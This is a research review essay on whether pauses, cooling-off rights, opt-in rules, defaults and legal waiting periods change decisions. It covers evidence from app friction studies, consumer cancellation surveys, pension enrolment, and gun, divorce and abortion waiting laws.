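*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 users for six weeks. After one sec interrupted them, users closed the app they had been about to use 36% of the time. They also tried to open such apps less often over time, and by the end they were actually opening them 57% less often. Two of the researchers have a stake in the product. Refinery29's *Will The ‘One Sec’ App Help Kill My Social Media Addiction?* names Riedel as its creator, and one sec describes Grüning as part of its team.

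To find out which part of the intervention mattered, Grüning and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 500 people could watch viral social media clips. The option to dismiss a clip reduced viewing the most. The delay also reduced viewing, but the message that asked people to deliberate did not. This doesn't fit well with the idea that friction works by making people think. Many people who open an app out of habit may already know that they would rather not, and so leave when given the option.

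A test by the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority found a similar overall effect. In *Disrupting social media habits* (2025), 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17 installed one sec, and its interventions cut their social media activity by 31% to 36% without making them less satisfied with it. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* describes a randomised trial of another app, Wellspent, which fills the screen with a prompt once users reach a time limit they have set. Participants spent less time on the apps that troubled them most, but the trial found no significant improvement in problematic social media use or in self-efficacy, people's belief that they can control their own behaviour.

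Pauses may also become less effective with repetition. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) examined logs from 1,039 one sec users and found that over time people tried to open the chosen apps less often, but continued to the app after the pause in a larger share of those attempts. The researchers interpret this as more intentional use, with fewer of the attempts made idly. The share would also rise if people habituated to the pause, paying less attention to it after seeing it repeatedly. The fall in attempts favours the researchers' interpretation, though both could be happening at once.

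The results for shopping are more mixed. In *Dark patterns in online shopping*, Sin, Harris and colleagues (2022) asked 1,945 people to pick the product they most wanted from ten Amazon best-sellers, without spending any money. Most then saw a sales message, such as "Limited Time Offer", and rated their urge to buy from 1 to 7. Some then watched a two-minute video as a delay, some listed three reasons for and against buying, and some counted the 1s in a grid of digits. These three groups then rated their urge again.

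Shoppers who waited two minutes felt less urge to buy than shoppers who had no task when the message was "limited time" (4.3 versus 5.3) or "high demand" (4.7 versus 5.3). The delay made no significant difference when the product came with a customer's praise. None of the tasks made a significant difference when the message was "Only 5 Left in Stock", but listing reasons lowered the urge under every other message. Counting digits lowered it only under the "limited time" message.

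Even the positive results are hard to trust because the comparison is flawed. Shoppers without a task gave only one rating, which was compared with everyone else's second rating. The urge fell between the first and second ratings in every group with a task, including people who had only counted digits and people who had seen no sales message. People may simply rate a product lower the second time they are asked about it.

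None of this shows how long a pause should be. *Not Too Long, Not Too Short* (2024) examined this for people writing short opinions online. In an experiment with 100 participants, there was a best length of reflection, measured in minutes, and extra time mainly helped those who had been taking less than that. In another experiment with 72 participants, four prompts all made people take longer, but none improved the quality of the discussion more than the others.

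### Larger stakes and longer commitments

In these experiments, researchers can add a group that waits without seeing the options, or one that gets the exit button but no delay. A legislature that makes couples wait for a divorce can't add such comparison groups. Experiments are therefore the best evidence on why a pause changes a decision. They suggest that the effect depends on what people know before the wait begins and how easily they can back out at the end.

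These experiments are much weaker evidence on how large the effect would be for a marriage or a gun purchase. It could be larger, because people have more reason to reconsider when more is at stake. There is a hint of this in the lottery version of the ultimatum game. The effect could also be smaller for people who have been thinking about the decision for months, unlike the Mechanical Turk workers. Grossmann warns that findings from a calm calculation about boxes may not apply to decisions that involve strong feelings. Imas and colleagues leave open whether their effect survives higher stakes, longer horizons or repeated use.

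An hour's delay also makes almost no difference to a participant whom the researchers are paying for three hours, so the experiments leave out most of the burden that a real waiting period can impose. And most participants stay until the end, while people outside the laboratory look for ways to avoid the wait. *Gradual Interventions* notes that phone users frequently dismiss timers, switch off reminders or abandon apps that lock them out. A buyer who faces a waiting period in one shop may likewise find another shop that has none.

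## Who uses cooling-off rights, and what changes when people must choose actively

While a buyer may be able to avoid one shop's waiting period by going to another shop, a cooling-off right usually applies to every contract of a given type. But the right only has an effect if the buyer uses it, or if the seller behaves better for fear that the buyer might.

### How often buyers cancel

Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, surveyed American businesses whose customers have three days to cancel. Research assistants phoned 1,875 businesses, nearly all home improvement contractors. Only 200 (10.7%) agreed to answer questions, and 155 of these said they gave customers written notice of the right to cancel. Among those 155, 35% said customers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% said 10% or more did.

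The businesses that answered may not be typical. Sovern points out that a seller who helps a researcher for nothing is probably more conscientious than most, and so less likely to push customers into deals they regret. Some sellers may also have underestimated their cancellations, out of optimism or embarrassment.

Still, the older American studies that Sovern reviews also found little use. In a 1969 study of a one-day right in Connecticut, only seven dealers said customers had ever used it. In 1981, researchers working for the FTC questioned more than 1,400 consumers, and none had used the FTC's three-day rule to cancel a purchase. Most buyers had little reason to, since 78% were very satisfied and only seven people recalled being dissatisfied before the product arrived. But about 82% received the product after the three days, so they had to decide whether to cancel without seeing it. In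 a companion study, executives of direct-selling companies estimated customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days.

Australians seem to cancel more. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) surveyed 1,500 residents of the state by phone. About four in ten had bought something with a cooling-off right in the previous two years, and 8% of everyone surveyed had used the right. So roughly one in five people with such a contract had cancelled at least one. The share of contracts cancelled must be lower, because someone who signed five and cancelled one counts as a canceller. Another 11% of those surveyed believed they had used a cooling-off right, but the researchers couldn't match their accounts to a purchase and a deadline that the law covered.

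Much of the gap between the two countries is probably due to differences in what people were buying. Most of the Victorian cancellations involved gas or electricity, where a household that changes its mind simply stays with its old supplier. Four in five followed a phone call or a visit from a salesperson. Builders in Victoria, by contrast, said that customers hardly ever cancelled. The large building firms typically take 12 to 15 weeks to get from a first meeting to a signed contract, and 20% to 25% of customers drop out during that time, so the hesitant ones have already left when the cooling-off period starts. Sovern surveyed mostly contractors, so some of their customers may also have made up their minds before they signed.

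The Victorians' reasons for cancelling suggest that a pause helps more by giving buyers time to learn something than by letting their excitement fade. Just over half said they had found that the deal was no better than their old one or would not benefit them, and 35% said the seller had misled them or described the product badly. Only 12% mentioned pressure from the salesperson, though people may not notice or admit that they were swayed.

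### Telling buyers about the right

A third of the Victorian buyers did not know about their cooling-off right when they bought. A written notice may not help much, because people often sign contracts without reading them. Sovern therefore compared 51 sellers who gave only the written notice with 106 who also told customers about the right. Of the sellers who gave only the notice, 53% said no customer ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told customers about the right.

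Sovern also found that sellers who told their customers about the right were more than twice as likely to report a cancellation rate above 1% (43%, against 20% of sellers who didn't tell them), but this result depends on how vague answers are counted. Eleven sellers, all of whom had told their customers, gave replies such as "very few", which Sovern counted as 1% to 5%. If those replies mean less than 1%, the 43% drops to about 33%, and with groups this small, chance could produce the remaining gap. The difference in the share of sellers with no cancellations at all doesn't depend on the vague answers.

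The sellers also chose whether to tell customers about the right to cancel. One said they avoided the subject because raising it might "induce a cancellation", and sellers who fear cancellations more have more reason to keep quiet. That would make spoken notice look less effective than it is. But a contractor who signs three contracts a year is more likely than a busy one to have seen no cancellations, whatever they tell customers. A firm could test the effect of spoken notice by giving it to a random half of its customers.

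One company sold "wealth education" courses for $3,000 to $6,000 at seminars where the atmosphere, according to its representative, was "hyper". The company told the Victorian researchers that the one time it drew attention to its refund period, about 70% of buyers asked for their money back, and it stopped mentioning refunds. This is one person's recollection of one event, but it suggests that low cancellation rates can hide a great deal of regret.

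Even buyers who know about the right may not use it. Sovern cites research in which people expected to cancel later but felt they had no time when the moment came. So the right can make people more willing to sign without much increasing their willingness to cancel. In Sovern's survey, 31% of sellers thought that customers were more willing to buy because they could cancel. At a telecommunications company in Victoria, 20% of customers cancelled while staff were using the cooling-off period as a "carrot" to close sales. After the company taught staff to stop, the rate fell to 5%.

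### Whether a seldom-used right deters pressure

In a 2014 article, Sovern doubts that the threat of cancellation keeps sellers honest, arguing that unscrupulous sellers are unlikely to fear something that rarely happens. However, the cancellation rate that matters to sellers is the one they would face if they started pressuring customers, which may be much higher than their current rate.

Suppose, for illustration, that high-pressure tactics win extra sales worth $300 in profit each, and that each cancellation costs the seller $200 in wasted time. The tactics are then profitable unless at least 60% of these extra buyers cancel. If only one in five cancelled, the tactics would still be very profitable. The telecommunications company did change its ways at a cancellation rate of 20%, which shows that sellers can respond to the cost of cancellations. But the tactic it gave up was using the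 right to cancel to lure buyers, which it could not have done without the right.

The direct evidence on deterrence is mostly anecdotal. At the FTC's 1971 hearings on its proposed rule, witnesses from several states said that complaints about doorstep selling had almost disappeared after their states introduced cooling-off laws. Michigan already had such a law, but the Michigan Consumer Council was still receiving complaints, and the buyer had asked the seller to cancel within three business days in only seven of 68 cases. Another witness said that 21 states and three cities had passed cooling-off laws by then. Researchers could have compared complaints, prices and sales tactics in those places with those in states that had no law yet. Without such a comparison, a fall in complaints might reflect a general decline in doorstep selling.

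Recent figures from Australia show that a cooling-off right does not eliminate pressure. Australians have ten business days to cancel a sale that the seller initiated. *Misleading and high pressure unsolicited sales practices widespread*, from the national consumer regulator (the ACCC), reports on a review announced in 2025. Two thirds of the people surveyed had felt pressured by uninvited sellers, and about 40% of those who had bought something in the past two years had regretted it. Things might be worse without the right. Buyers also said that only 63% of salespeople had told them about it and only 54% had given them a written copy of the agreement.

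In Michel and Stenzel's model, requiring customers to confirm a purchase after a wait does not always help them, and neither does a right of return, because sellers can also change their prices. A researcher could tell whether a required confirmation had helped by checking whether the number of sales rose or fell. To judge a right of return, the researcher would need to know the number of potential customers as well as sales, prices and return rates, because those three figures can be the same whether customers misjudge their future tastes or judge them correctly. These results hold for a single seller who understands the customers' biases, so the effects of such laws may be even harder to judge in real markets.

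### Making the sale lapse unless the buyer confirms it

Under a cooling-off right, a purchase stands unless the buyer cancels it. Some reformers would reverse this default with a "double opt-in", in which the sale lapses unless the buyer confirms it later. As early as 1970, the US National Consumer Law Center drafted a model law under which a doorstep sale would not bind buyers until they confirmed it in writing.

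Harrison and Newton tested the idea at Deakin University in Australia. As Harrison, in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work*, explains, 759 people took part in an online survey in which they made an initial choice and could later change it. The Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn’t work* (2016), published by the advocacy group that commissioned the study, gives the main results:

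| What participants had to do to change the outcome | Share who changed it |
|---|---|
| Make contact to cancel | 0% |
| Make contact to opt in | 0% |
| Answer when someone contacted them and asked whether they wanted to opt in | 30% |

The Consumer Action Law Centre concluded that an opt-in rule may protect people far better than a right to cancel, but the results support a narrower conclusion. People who had to make contact did nothing, whether that kept the contract or ended it. Only people who were asked a question revealed anything about their preferences. An opt-in rule would therefore free buyers from contracts they don't want, but it would also cancel contracts they do want.

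Harrison proposes that a buyer should have to contact the company between 24 and 48 hours after signing, and that the company should not be allowed to contact the buyer in the meantime. This would keep the salesperson away, but it closely resembles the condition in which nobody opted in. A neutral message from someone other than the seller, asking "Do you still want this?", might prompt the buyer to decide without sales pressure.

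Real buyers are probably less passive than the participants in the online survey. In Victoria, 8% of residents had cancelled a real contract, while none of the survey participants cancelled. People who expect to pay thousands of dollars have a better reason to phone and cancel than people filling in a questionnaire. By the same reasoning, many buyers who really wanted a product would confirm the order.

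Double opt-in can be justified even if buyers don't choose well, because a missed purchase is easier to correct than a mistaken one. Suppose that 40 of 100 buyers will regret a purchase, and that none of the 100 will take the extra step of cancelling or confirming it. With a right to cancel, 40 people are stuck with something they don't want. With double opt-in, 60 people miss out on something they would have liked, but they can order it again the next day. The argument is weaker where delay is harmful, such as when a household's boiler breaks down in winter.

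The ACCC now recommends replacing the ten-day right with an opt-in rule, under which a buyer would have to confirm the sale separately from the sales conversation before the seller could take payment. Both industry and consumer advocates have objected to reforms of this kind. When Harrison's study appeared, an industry representative told The New Daily (2016) that doorstep and telephone selling drive prices down, and that only about four in 10,000 doorstep sales led to a complaint. The Consumer Action Law Centre wanted a complete ban on uninvited selling, and notes in *ACCC releases blistering report on harms but falls short* that salespeople routinely ignore "Do Not Knock" stickers. Salespeople who ignore the stickers may also be willing to fake a confirmation or coach the buyer through it.

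### Pension forms that people must return

The Deakin participants who were contacted and asked came close to making an active choice, but in a true active choice the procedure stops until the person answers. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied one in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, using records from a large US company. Until late 1997, the company required new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join its 401(k) plan, a workplace pension savings account. It then moved enrolment to a telephone system, after which anyone who did nothing stayed out of the plan.

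Three months after being hired, 69% of the employees who had to return the form had joined, compared with 41% of those hired a year later under the telephone system. The later group took about 30 months of employment to reach the level of saving that the earlier group had reached in three. The company did not assign employees to the two systems at random, so other differences between the two years may have contributed to the gap. But because the later group caught up slowly, the data suggest that many of them had wanted to join all along and kept putting it off.

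Active choice has an advantage over a pause here. Present bias doesn't fade, so extra time only gives people longer to postpone a tedious form, while a deadline and a required answer prevent them from postponing it. The company's procedure used both, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the effect.

Carroll and colleagues also modeled when forcing a choice is better than setting a default. In their model, each worker has an ideal saving rate and loses money for as long as they stay at a different one. Changing the rate takes more effort on some days than on others, and workers with present bias wait too long for a convenient day.

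To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the default is to save 6% of pay. Filling in the form usually costs a worker $60 worth of effort, and being at the wrong saving rate costs $20 a month.

| Workers | Cost per worker with the default | Cost per worker with a forced choice on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| All want to save 6% | $0 | $60 |
| Half want 0% and half want 12%, and they put off the form for ten months | $260 | $60 |
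| Half want 0% and half want 12%, and they fill in the form after one month, on a quiet day when it costs only $20 | $40 | $60 |

If everyone wants the same thing, a good default saves them the trouble of choosing. If people want different things, forcing a choice works much better when they procrastinate, but letting them decide in their own time is better when they don't. For people who procrastinate only a little, the best default in the model is sometimes one that suits hardly anyone, because it gives them a reason to leave it soon.

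This assumes people know their ideal saving rate. A worker who doesn't understand pensions may spend $60 worth of effort choosing a rate that also costs them $20 a month. Carroll and colleagues found that a lack of financial knowledge favours automatic enrolment over a forced choice.

### Whether the question changes the answer

An active choice can also affect what people want. *Active Decisions and Prosocial Behaviour* (Stutzer, Goette and Zehnder, 2011) describes a field experiment on blood donation with university students in Zurich. The researchers asked some students individually to say yes or no to giving blood, while others only had the opportunity to donate. Being asked led more students to give blood if they had not already thought the matter through, but had no noticeable effect on those with settled views.

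Stutzer and colleagues think that the question made undecided students work out what they cared about, and that saying yes then committed them to it. Imas and colleagues explain their waiting experiments similarly, saying that people use the time to picture the consequences. But giving blood is socially approved, so some students may have said yes because it was embarrassing to say no. The change also appeared in only one group of participants, which is weaker evidence than a change across the whole sample. More donated blood clearly benefits patients, but it doesn't show whether the donors made a better decision by their own standards.

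A procedure with no formal default may still favour one answer. *The prevalence and potential harm of defaults in online shopping*, a British study from 2024, treats an option as a default if a retailer preselects it, makes it look preselected or displays it more prominently. By that standard, a pop-up with a large green "Yes" and a small grey "No" has a default, so it is not much of an active choice even though the customer must press one of them.

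### How strong defaults are

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default shifted choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations. If the outcome follows a bell curve, about 75% of people given the default would be above the average for people without it. The effect varied a great deal, and in two studies the default shifted choices away from the option.

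Defaults had larger effects when people saw them as a recommendation or as something they already had. A signed contract fits the second case well, since cancelling it feels like giving something up. Defaults also affected consumer purchases more than environmental choices. Both findings are consistent with the low use of cooling-off rights, although awareness of the rights and satisfaction with the purchase also matter.

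The average may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. This bias led to a public dispute in 2022 over nudges, which change how a choice is presented but not the options or their prices. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies in *The effectiveness of nudging* and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, after a correction to the original figure. They saw signs of publication bias but believed a substantial effect remained. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data by averaging over several models of how journals select studies, and estimated the average effect at 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14.

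The average is hard to use because the studies cover reminders, labels, canteen layouts and much else besides defaults. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied enough for some nudges to work even if the average nudge doesn't. The 28-point difference in pension enrolment is much too large to dismiss on the grounds that small studies of food labels went unpublished.

For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained every trial that two large American "nudge units" had run, published or not, which avoided the problem of missing studies. These 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. So the typical nudge seems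 to have a real but small effect. These trials reveal little about defaults, however, because government agencies mostly send letters and emails.

A strong default can determine whether people join a pension plan, but it may add less to their retirement savings than it first appears to. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues followed employees in nine American pension plans over the longer term. Many left their jobs and withdrew their savings when they did. After accounting for this, the researchers found that automatic enrolment raised saving by only about 0.6% of income.

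### When active choice becomes sludge

These results suggest requiring an active choice only when people's preferences vary too much for one default to suit most of them, people know enough to answer sensibly, and the question comes up rarely. Employees filling in a pension form have varied preferences and rarely face the question, and many of them know enough to answer it. If these conditions aren't met, the required choice can become sludge.

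Scholars define "sludge" differently, as Santos Silva and García-Micó (2024) recount in *Cooling-Off Hot Deals*. Richard Thaler called it "nudging for evil", while Cass Sunstein prefers to keep the term for burdens that do more harm than good. Santos Silva and García-Micó use it for any deliberate obstacle, including useful ones. They argue that the European right to return online purchases encourages people to order too much, and that the returns waste packaging and fuel. They would impose a cooling-off period before the contract, but only on customers who return far more than average.

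Targeting the delay at frequent returners spares most shoppers. But the delay is mainly meant to protect the environment, so frequent returners could bear the burden without making better decisions for themselves. Whether the delay counts as sludge in Sunstein's sense depends on how large the benefit to everyone else is.

Used-car sales in Victoria show how an active choice can fail when people don't understand it. Buyers had three days to cancel but could give up that right by signing a waiver if they wanted the car sooner. According to Consumer Affairs Victoria, buyers usually first heard about the waiver when they arrived to collect the car, and signed it because they wanted to drive home. Some dealers obtained waivers in 30% to 40% of sales. The regulator's complaint records also showed that not all buyers understood what they were signing. The waiver gave dealers a way around the cooling-off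 right, and it's doubtful that it helped many buyers to think.

Victoria had a stricter rule for houses and building contracts, under which buyers needed legal advice before they could waive their cooling-off right. This makes an informed choice more likely, but the advice would cost too much to require for a $60 kettle. Extra steps also become impractical when they are repeated often. Ten minutes spent once on a pension form can affect decades of saving, but a form that takes ten minutes every day takes about 60 hours a year. People also have a reason to answer without reading when a question is frequent.

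An approval prompt from an AI agent is also an active choice. It often meets the first condition, because whether a user wants a file deleted depends on the file. But the user may not understand the command, and the next prompt may arrive within minutes. Some products therefore offer standing permission rules, which let users make one choice in advance instead of many small ones.

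## What happened where the law imposed a waiting period

Unlike a cooling-off right, a waiting period applies to everyone who wants to go ahead. Researchers can therefore count what people do before and after the law begins, but they need to interpret the counts carefully. A wait prevents some acts, because people change their minds or an urge passes, and only postpones others. It also deters some people from starting, because waiting is too much trouble.

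### Comparing places before and after a law

In June 2015, Wisconsin repealed its 48-hour wait for handguns. If suicides then rose, the cause might be the repeal or something else that happened that year. Researchers therefore compare the change in Wisconsin with the change over the same period in states that kept their waiting periods, a method known as difference-in-differences. In an invented example, if gun suicides rose by 8% in Wisconsin and 5% elsewhere, researchers would attribute the extra three percentage points to the repeal. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* describes a refinement of this method for the Wisconsin case, using eight states that kept their waiting periods as the comparison. Oliphant (2022), cited in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026), found that suicides rose after the repeal.

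The method assumes that Wisconsin would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other states. This assumption fails if the state changed another gun law at the same time, or if legislators acted because violence was already rising or falling. The comparison also understates the effect of a wait if buyers can avoid it by crossing a border.

Comparing states at a single date is less reliable. In 2020, Massachusetts had 1.8 gun suicides per 100,000 people and Wyoming had 20.9, but states with strict gun laws also tend to have fewer guns, as *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* points out. According to The Trace (2020), the research organisation RAND excludes such comparisons from its reviews of gun policy and counts only studies that go beyond correlation, such as those that track states before and after a change in the law.

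### The case for a large effect on homicide

The best-known estimate comes from Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*. They collected every change in state waiting periods from 1970 to 2014. The waits typically lasted two to seven days, and 44 states (counting Washington, D.C.) had one at some point. In simplified form, their model is

ln(death rate) = state effect + year effect + β × wait + γ × background check + other factors

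The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states such as Texas and Vermont, and the year effect accounts for national trends, so β measures the change that accompanies a waiting period. For gun homicides β was −0.186, a fall of about 17%. This estimate is imprecise, and is consistent with a true fall of anywhere from about 5% to 28%. Homicides without guns did not change significantly, so killers don't seem to have switched weapons. Gun suicides fell by 7% to 11%, depending on which other factors the model included.

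State legislators may choose when to pass a law for reasons connected with crime, so Luca and colleagues ran a second test on a change imposed by federal law. From February 1994, the Brady Act required background checks on handgun sales by licensed dealers and a five-day wait to allow time for the check. An instant computer check replaced the federal wait in November 1998. Luca and colleagues counted 19 states that had a new waiting period only because of the Act. Others already had one or ran their own instant checks. The estimated fall in gun homicides was again 17%, and the estimated fall in gun suicides was 6%.

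Ludwig and Cook's *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act* (2000) compared states subject to the Act with exempt states and found no clear effect on homicide. Luca and colleagues objected that this comparison put some states in the wrong group. Tennessee, for example, was subject to the Act but already had a 15-day wait, so the Act could hardly have given buyers there more time to cool off. Idaho had the federal wait for only about four months before it set up instant checks. Luca and colleagues reclassified 16 states in total.

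The new coding is more accurate for the study's question, but the result still depends on separating the effect of the wait from that of the background check that usually came with it. Without an adjustment for background checks, the estimated fall in gun homicides in the Brady test was about 10% and could have been due to chance.

### Why the homicide estimate is in dispute

When the study came out in 2017, critics raised two objections in Newsweek. Siegel, a public health researcher, thought that other laws, such as background checks, might explain the fall. The model adjusts for background checks, and the estimate barely changed when Luca and colleagues also adjusted for handgun permits and concealed-carry laws. But they acknowledge that they couldn't account for everything that varied between states over time, such as policing and drug use.

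Kopel, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that the estimate was implausible because it would mean that lawful buyers commit 17% of gun homicides within a few days of getting their guns. That would follow if a wait could prevent killings only while it lasted, but someone who gives up on buying a gun in a bad week also won't have one if an argument turns violent the following year.

There is some evidence that waits deter purchases in this way. After the presidential election and the Sandy Hook school shooting in late 2012, Americans rushed to buy guns, partly because they feared stricter laws. In *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides*, Koenig and Schindler (2023) compared states that already had a purchase delay with states that did not. Over six months, handgun sales rose less in the states with a delay, and homicide rates there were 2% lower in relative terms. An earlier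 draft (Koenig and Schindler, 2018) put the difference in sales at 14%. Google searches suggested that people in the states with delays were no less interested in buying a gun, so many of them apparently wanted one at the time but never got it. Many of the additional killings in the other states arose from arguments, and most of the additional killings of women took place in the victim's home.

The delay laws were already in force, so legislators could not have timed them to the surge. The states might still have reacted differently to the shooting for other reasons. The 2% figure covers all homicides and measures only how the laws changed the effect of one surge in demand, so it is not a direct check on the 17% figure.

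The timing in Luca and colleagues' data is another reason for caution. Compared with earlier years, gun homicides were about 4% lower two years before a waiting period began, 7% lower one year before, 10% lower in the year it began and 16% lower the year after. The first three differences could each be chance, and Luca and colleagues conclude that the effect appears only once the law is in place. But the figures also fit a decline that had started earlier and would have continued anyway. When the researchers allowed each state its own long-term trend, the estimated reduction in gun homicides shrank to about 12% in the fully adjusted model, but remained statistically significant.

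Using a different method, Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024) estimated in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by only 1%, with a plausible range from a 13% fall to a 14% rise. They estimated the effects of several gun laws together, using changes in death rates over the first five years after each law. They also adjusted for gun ownership, incarceration and the party in power, none of which was in Luca and colleagues' main model.

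Schell and colleagues started by assuming, based on a survey of experts, that a single gun law is unlikely to change deaths by more than about 20% in either direction, and is as likely to raise them as to lower them. This assumption pulls uncertain estimates towards zero. The two studies' ranges overlap, so a true fall of around 10% would be compatible with both. Schell and colleagues warn against treating an uncertain estimate for one law as proof that the law doesn't work. In their data, a full set of restrictive gun laws was associated with 20% fewer gun deaths than a full set of permissive ones, even though most of the laws had small and uncertain effects individually.

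### Suicide

Waiting periods are better suited to preventing suicide, because the crisis is often short and methods differ widely in how often they are fatal. About 90% of suicide attempts with a gun are fatal, compared with roughly 53% for hanging. If 100 people who would have used a gun turned to hanging instead, about 37 more would survive. Some would not make another attempt once the crisis had passed.

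Most estimates are modest. Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, found that purchase delays reduce gun suicides by 2% to 5%, with no significant rise in other suicides or change in homicides. Donohue, Cai and Ravi (2023), in *Age and Suicide Impulsivity*, explain why some earlier figures may be too high. When states change their laws in different years, the usual method sometimes uses a state that adopted a wait early as the comparison for one that adopted it later. This comparison distorts the result if the first law's effect is still growing or if effects differ between states. Donohue and colleagues instead compared the counties affected by each change with counties whose law stayed the same throughout. On the same broad set of data, the old method gave a 7% fall in gun suicides, while the new one gave a 3.3% fall that was significant only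 at the looser 10% level.

The fall was largest among people aged 21 to 34, at 6.1%. For older adults it was under 3% and could have been due to chance. Donohue and colleagues attribute the difference to impulsiveness, noting that periods of intense suicidal thinking last a few hours on average. A wait of several days outlasts most of them. Young adults may also be less likely to have a gun at home already, but Donohue and colleagues found that gun ownership rates did not explain the pattern.

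Hadah and colleagues report a larger effect. Using county records from 1959 to 2019, they found that gun suicides fell by 12% after states adopted a waiting period and rose by 4.5% after states repealed one. The falls were larger where waits were longer. However, some of their other results suggest that delaying gun purchases doesn't explain all of this. Suicides by other methods rose by 12.6% after repeals. They also fell among men after adoptions, although a wait for a gun shouldn't do much to prevent them. Hadah and colleagues accept that states may have changed mental health services or other policies around the same time. Their largest estimate, a 40% fall among people over 55, contradicts Donohue and colleagues' finding on age, but it isn't statistically significant.

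ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026) summarises a study by Arnold and Priestley, who found about 5% fewer gun suicides and 2% fewer suicides overall with a waiting period. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one. We would expect this pattern if waiting periods work by delaying access to a gun, and it suggests that a national law could have a larger effect than a single state's.

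The table gives the main estimates. A minus sign means fewer deaths where there is a wait.

| Study | Gun suicides | Homicides |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, 1970–2014 | −7% to −11% | −17% (gun homicides) |
| The same, with state trends and other adjustments | About −1%, could be chance | −12% (gun homicides) |
| The same, Brady Act test | −6% | −17% (gun homicides) |
| Edwards and colleagues | −2% to −5% | No significant change |
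| Donohue and colleagues | −3.3% | Not estimated |
| Schell and colleagues | −2%, could be chance | −1%, could be chance (gun homicides) |
| Arnold and Priestley | About −5% | Not estimated |
| Hadah and colleagues, adoption of a wait | −12% | Not estimated |

Psychiatric News' *Requiring Handgun Permits, Waiting Periods, and Licenses for Concealed Carry* describes a newer study, from April 2026, in which waiting periods were associated with a 13% lower rate of gun suicide, a larger difference than any of those above. But the study's design doesn't support conclusions about cause and effect, so it adds little to the studies in the table.

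In January, RAND (2026) published the fifth and last scheduled edition of its review, which covers 207 studies. Napoletano (2026) reports in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* that RAND finds "moderate" evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, but only "limited" evidence that they reduce total suicides and gun homicides. RAND gives its highest rating, "supportive", to laws on storing guns safely away from children. These ratings describe the quality of the evidence, not the size of the effect. The safest conclusion seems to be that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by a few percent. An effect on homicide is plausible, but 17% is probably too high.

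To produce such a fall, the wait must have prevented some deaths rather than only delaying them. If people who wanted to die had waited five days and then used the gun, nearly all of these deaths would still have occurred in the same calendar year, and the annual count would hardly have changed. The wait seems to work mainly by keeping people from getting a gun while the impulse lasts. A person who collects the gun after the crisis has passed is also safer, so the wait can work without changing anyone's mind about buying one. For homicide, the fall in sales suggests that the wait also works by deterring some purchases.

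### Divorce

A waiting period may well postpone divorces rather than prevent them, because a couple who wait it out can still separate. Since January 2021, Chinese couples who divorce by agreement have had to wait 30 days after applying, and either spouse can withdraw the application during that time. Both must then return in person within another 30 days or the application lapses, much as a doorstep sale would lapse under a double opt-in if the buyer didn't confirm it.

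Registered divorces in China fell 43% in 2021, from about 3.7 million to 2.1 million, according to the Ministry of Civil Affairs. If the rule had only delayed each divorce by a month, the fall would have been about 8%, or one month's worth. Much of the initial drop came from couples who had hurried to divorce before the rule took effect. More than a million couples registered a divorce in the last quarter of 2020, and only about 300,000 did so in the next quarter.

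Other couples went to court, where the 30-day rule does not apply. Court-granted divorces rose from about 600,000 in 2020 to about a million in 2023. Registered divorces had also recovered to about 2.6 million by then. The total was still well below its 2019 level of 4.7 million, but it is hard to tell how much of that drop the rule caused, because the number of marriages had been falling for years and the rule began everywhere on the same day, leaving no region without it for comparison.

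South Korea offers a better test, because its courts introduced a compulsory wait at different times. Lee (2013), in *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-Off Period on Divorce*, used these differences to find that the wait reduced divorce. So a wait can probably prevent some divorces as well as postpone others. But couples who don't return to court have not necessarily reconciled. One spouse may refuse to appear a second time, or the couple may live apart without divorcing, so the number of divorces doesn't show whether couples changed their minds or the wait made divorce harder to get.

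### Abortion

Many American states have required a wait between a counselling session and an abortion. Supporters want to give women time to reflect, while opponents see the wait as an obstacle for women who have already decided. People also disagree about whether fewer abortions would be good, but researchers can study how the laws work without settling that.

Roberts, Turok and colleagues (2016), in *Utah's 72-Hour Waiting Period for Abortion*, surveyed women at their first visit and reached 309 of them three weeks later. By then, 86% had had an abortion and 8% no longer wanted one. The others had miscarried, had turned out not to be pregnant, or were still seeking an abortion. On average, eight days passed between the two visits, well over the legal minimum, because women also had to arrange appointments, time off work and travel. The wait itself probably persuaded at most 8% of these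 women, since some would have changed their minds without it. The survey missed anyone the law had discouraged from coming to a clinic.

In 2015, Tennessee introduced a 48-hour waiting period for abortions that required an additional trip to the clinic. In *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion*, Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2021) used population data to compare Tennessee with other states and found that the share of abortions in the second trimester rose by more than half. The total number of abortions also seemed to fall, but they were less certain about that result.

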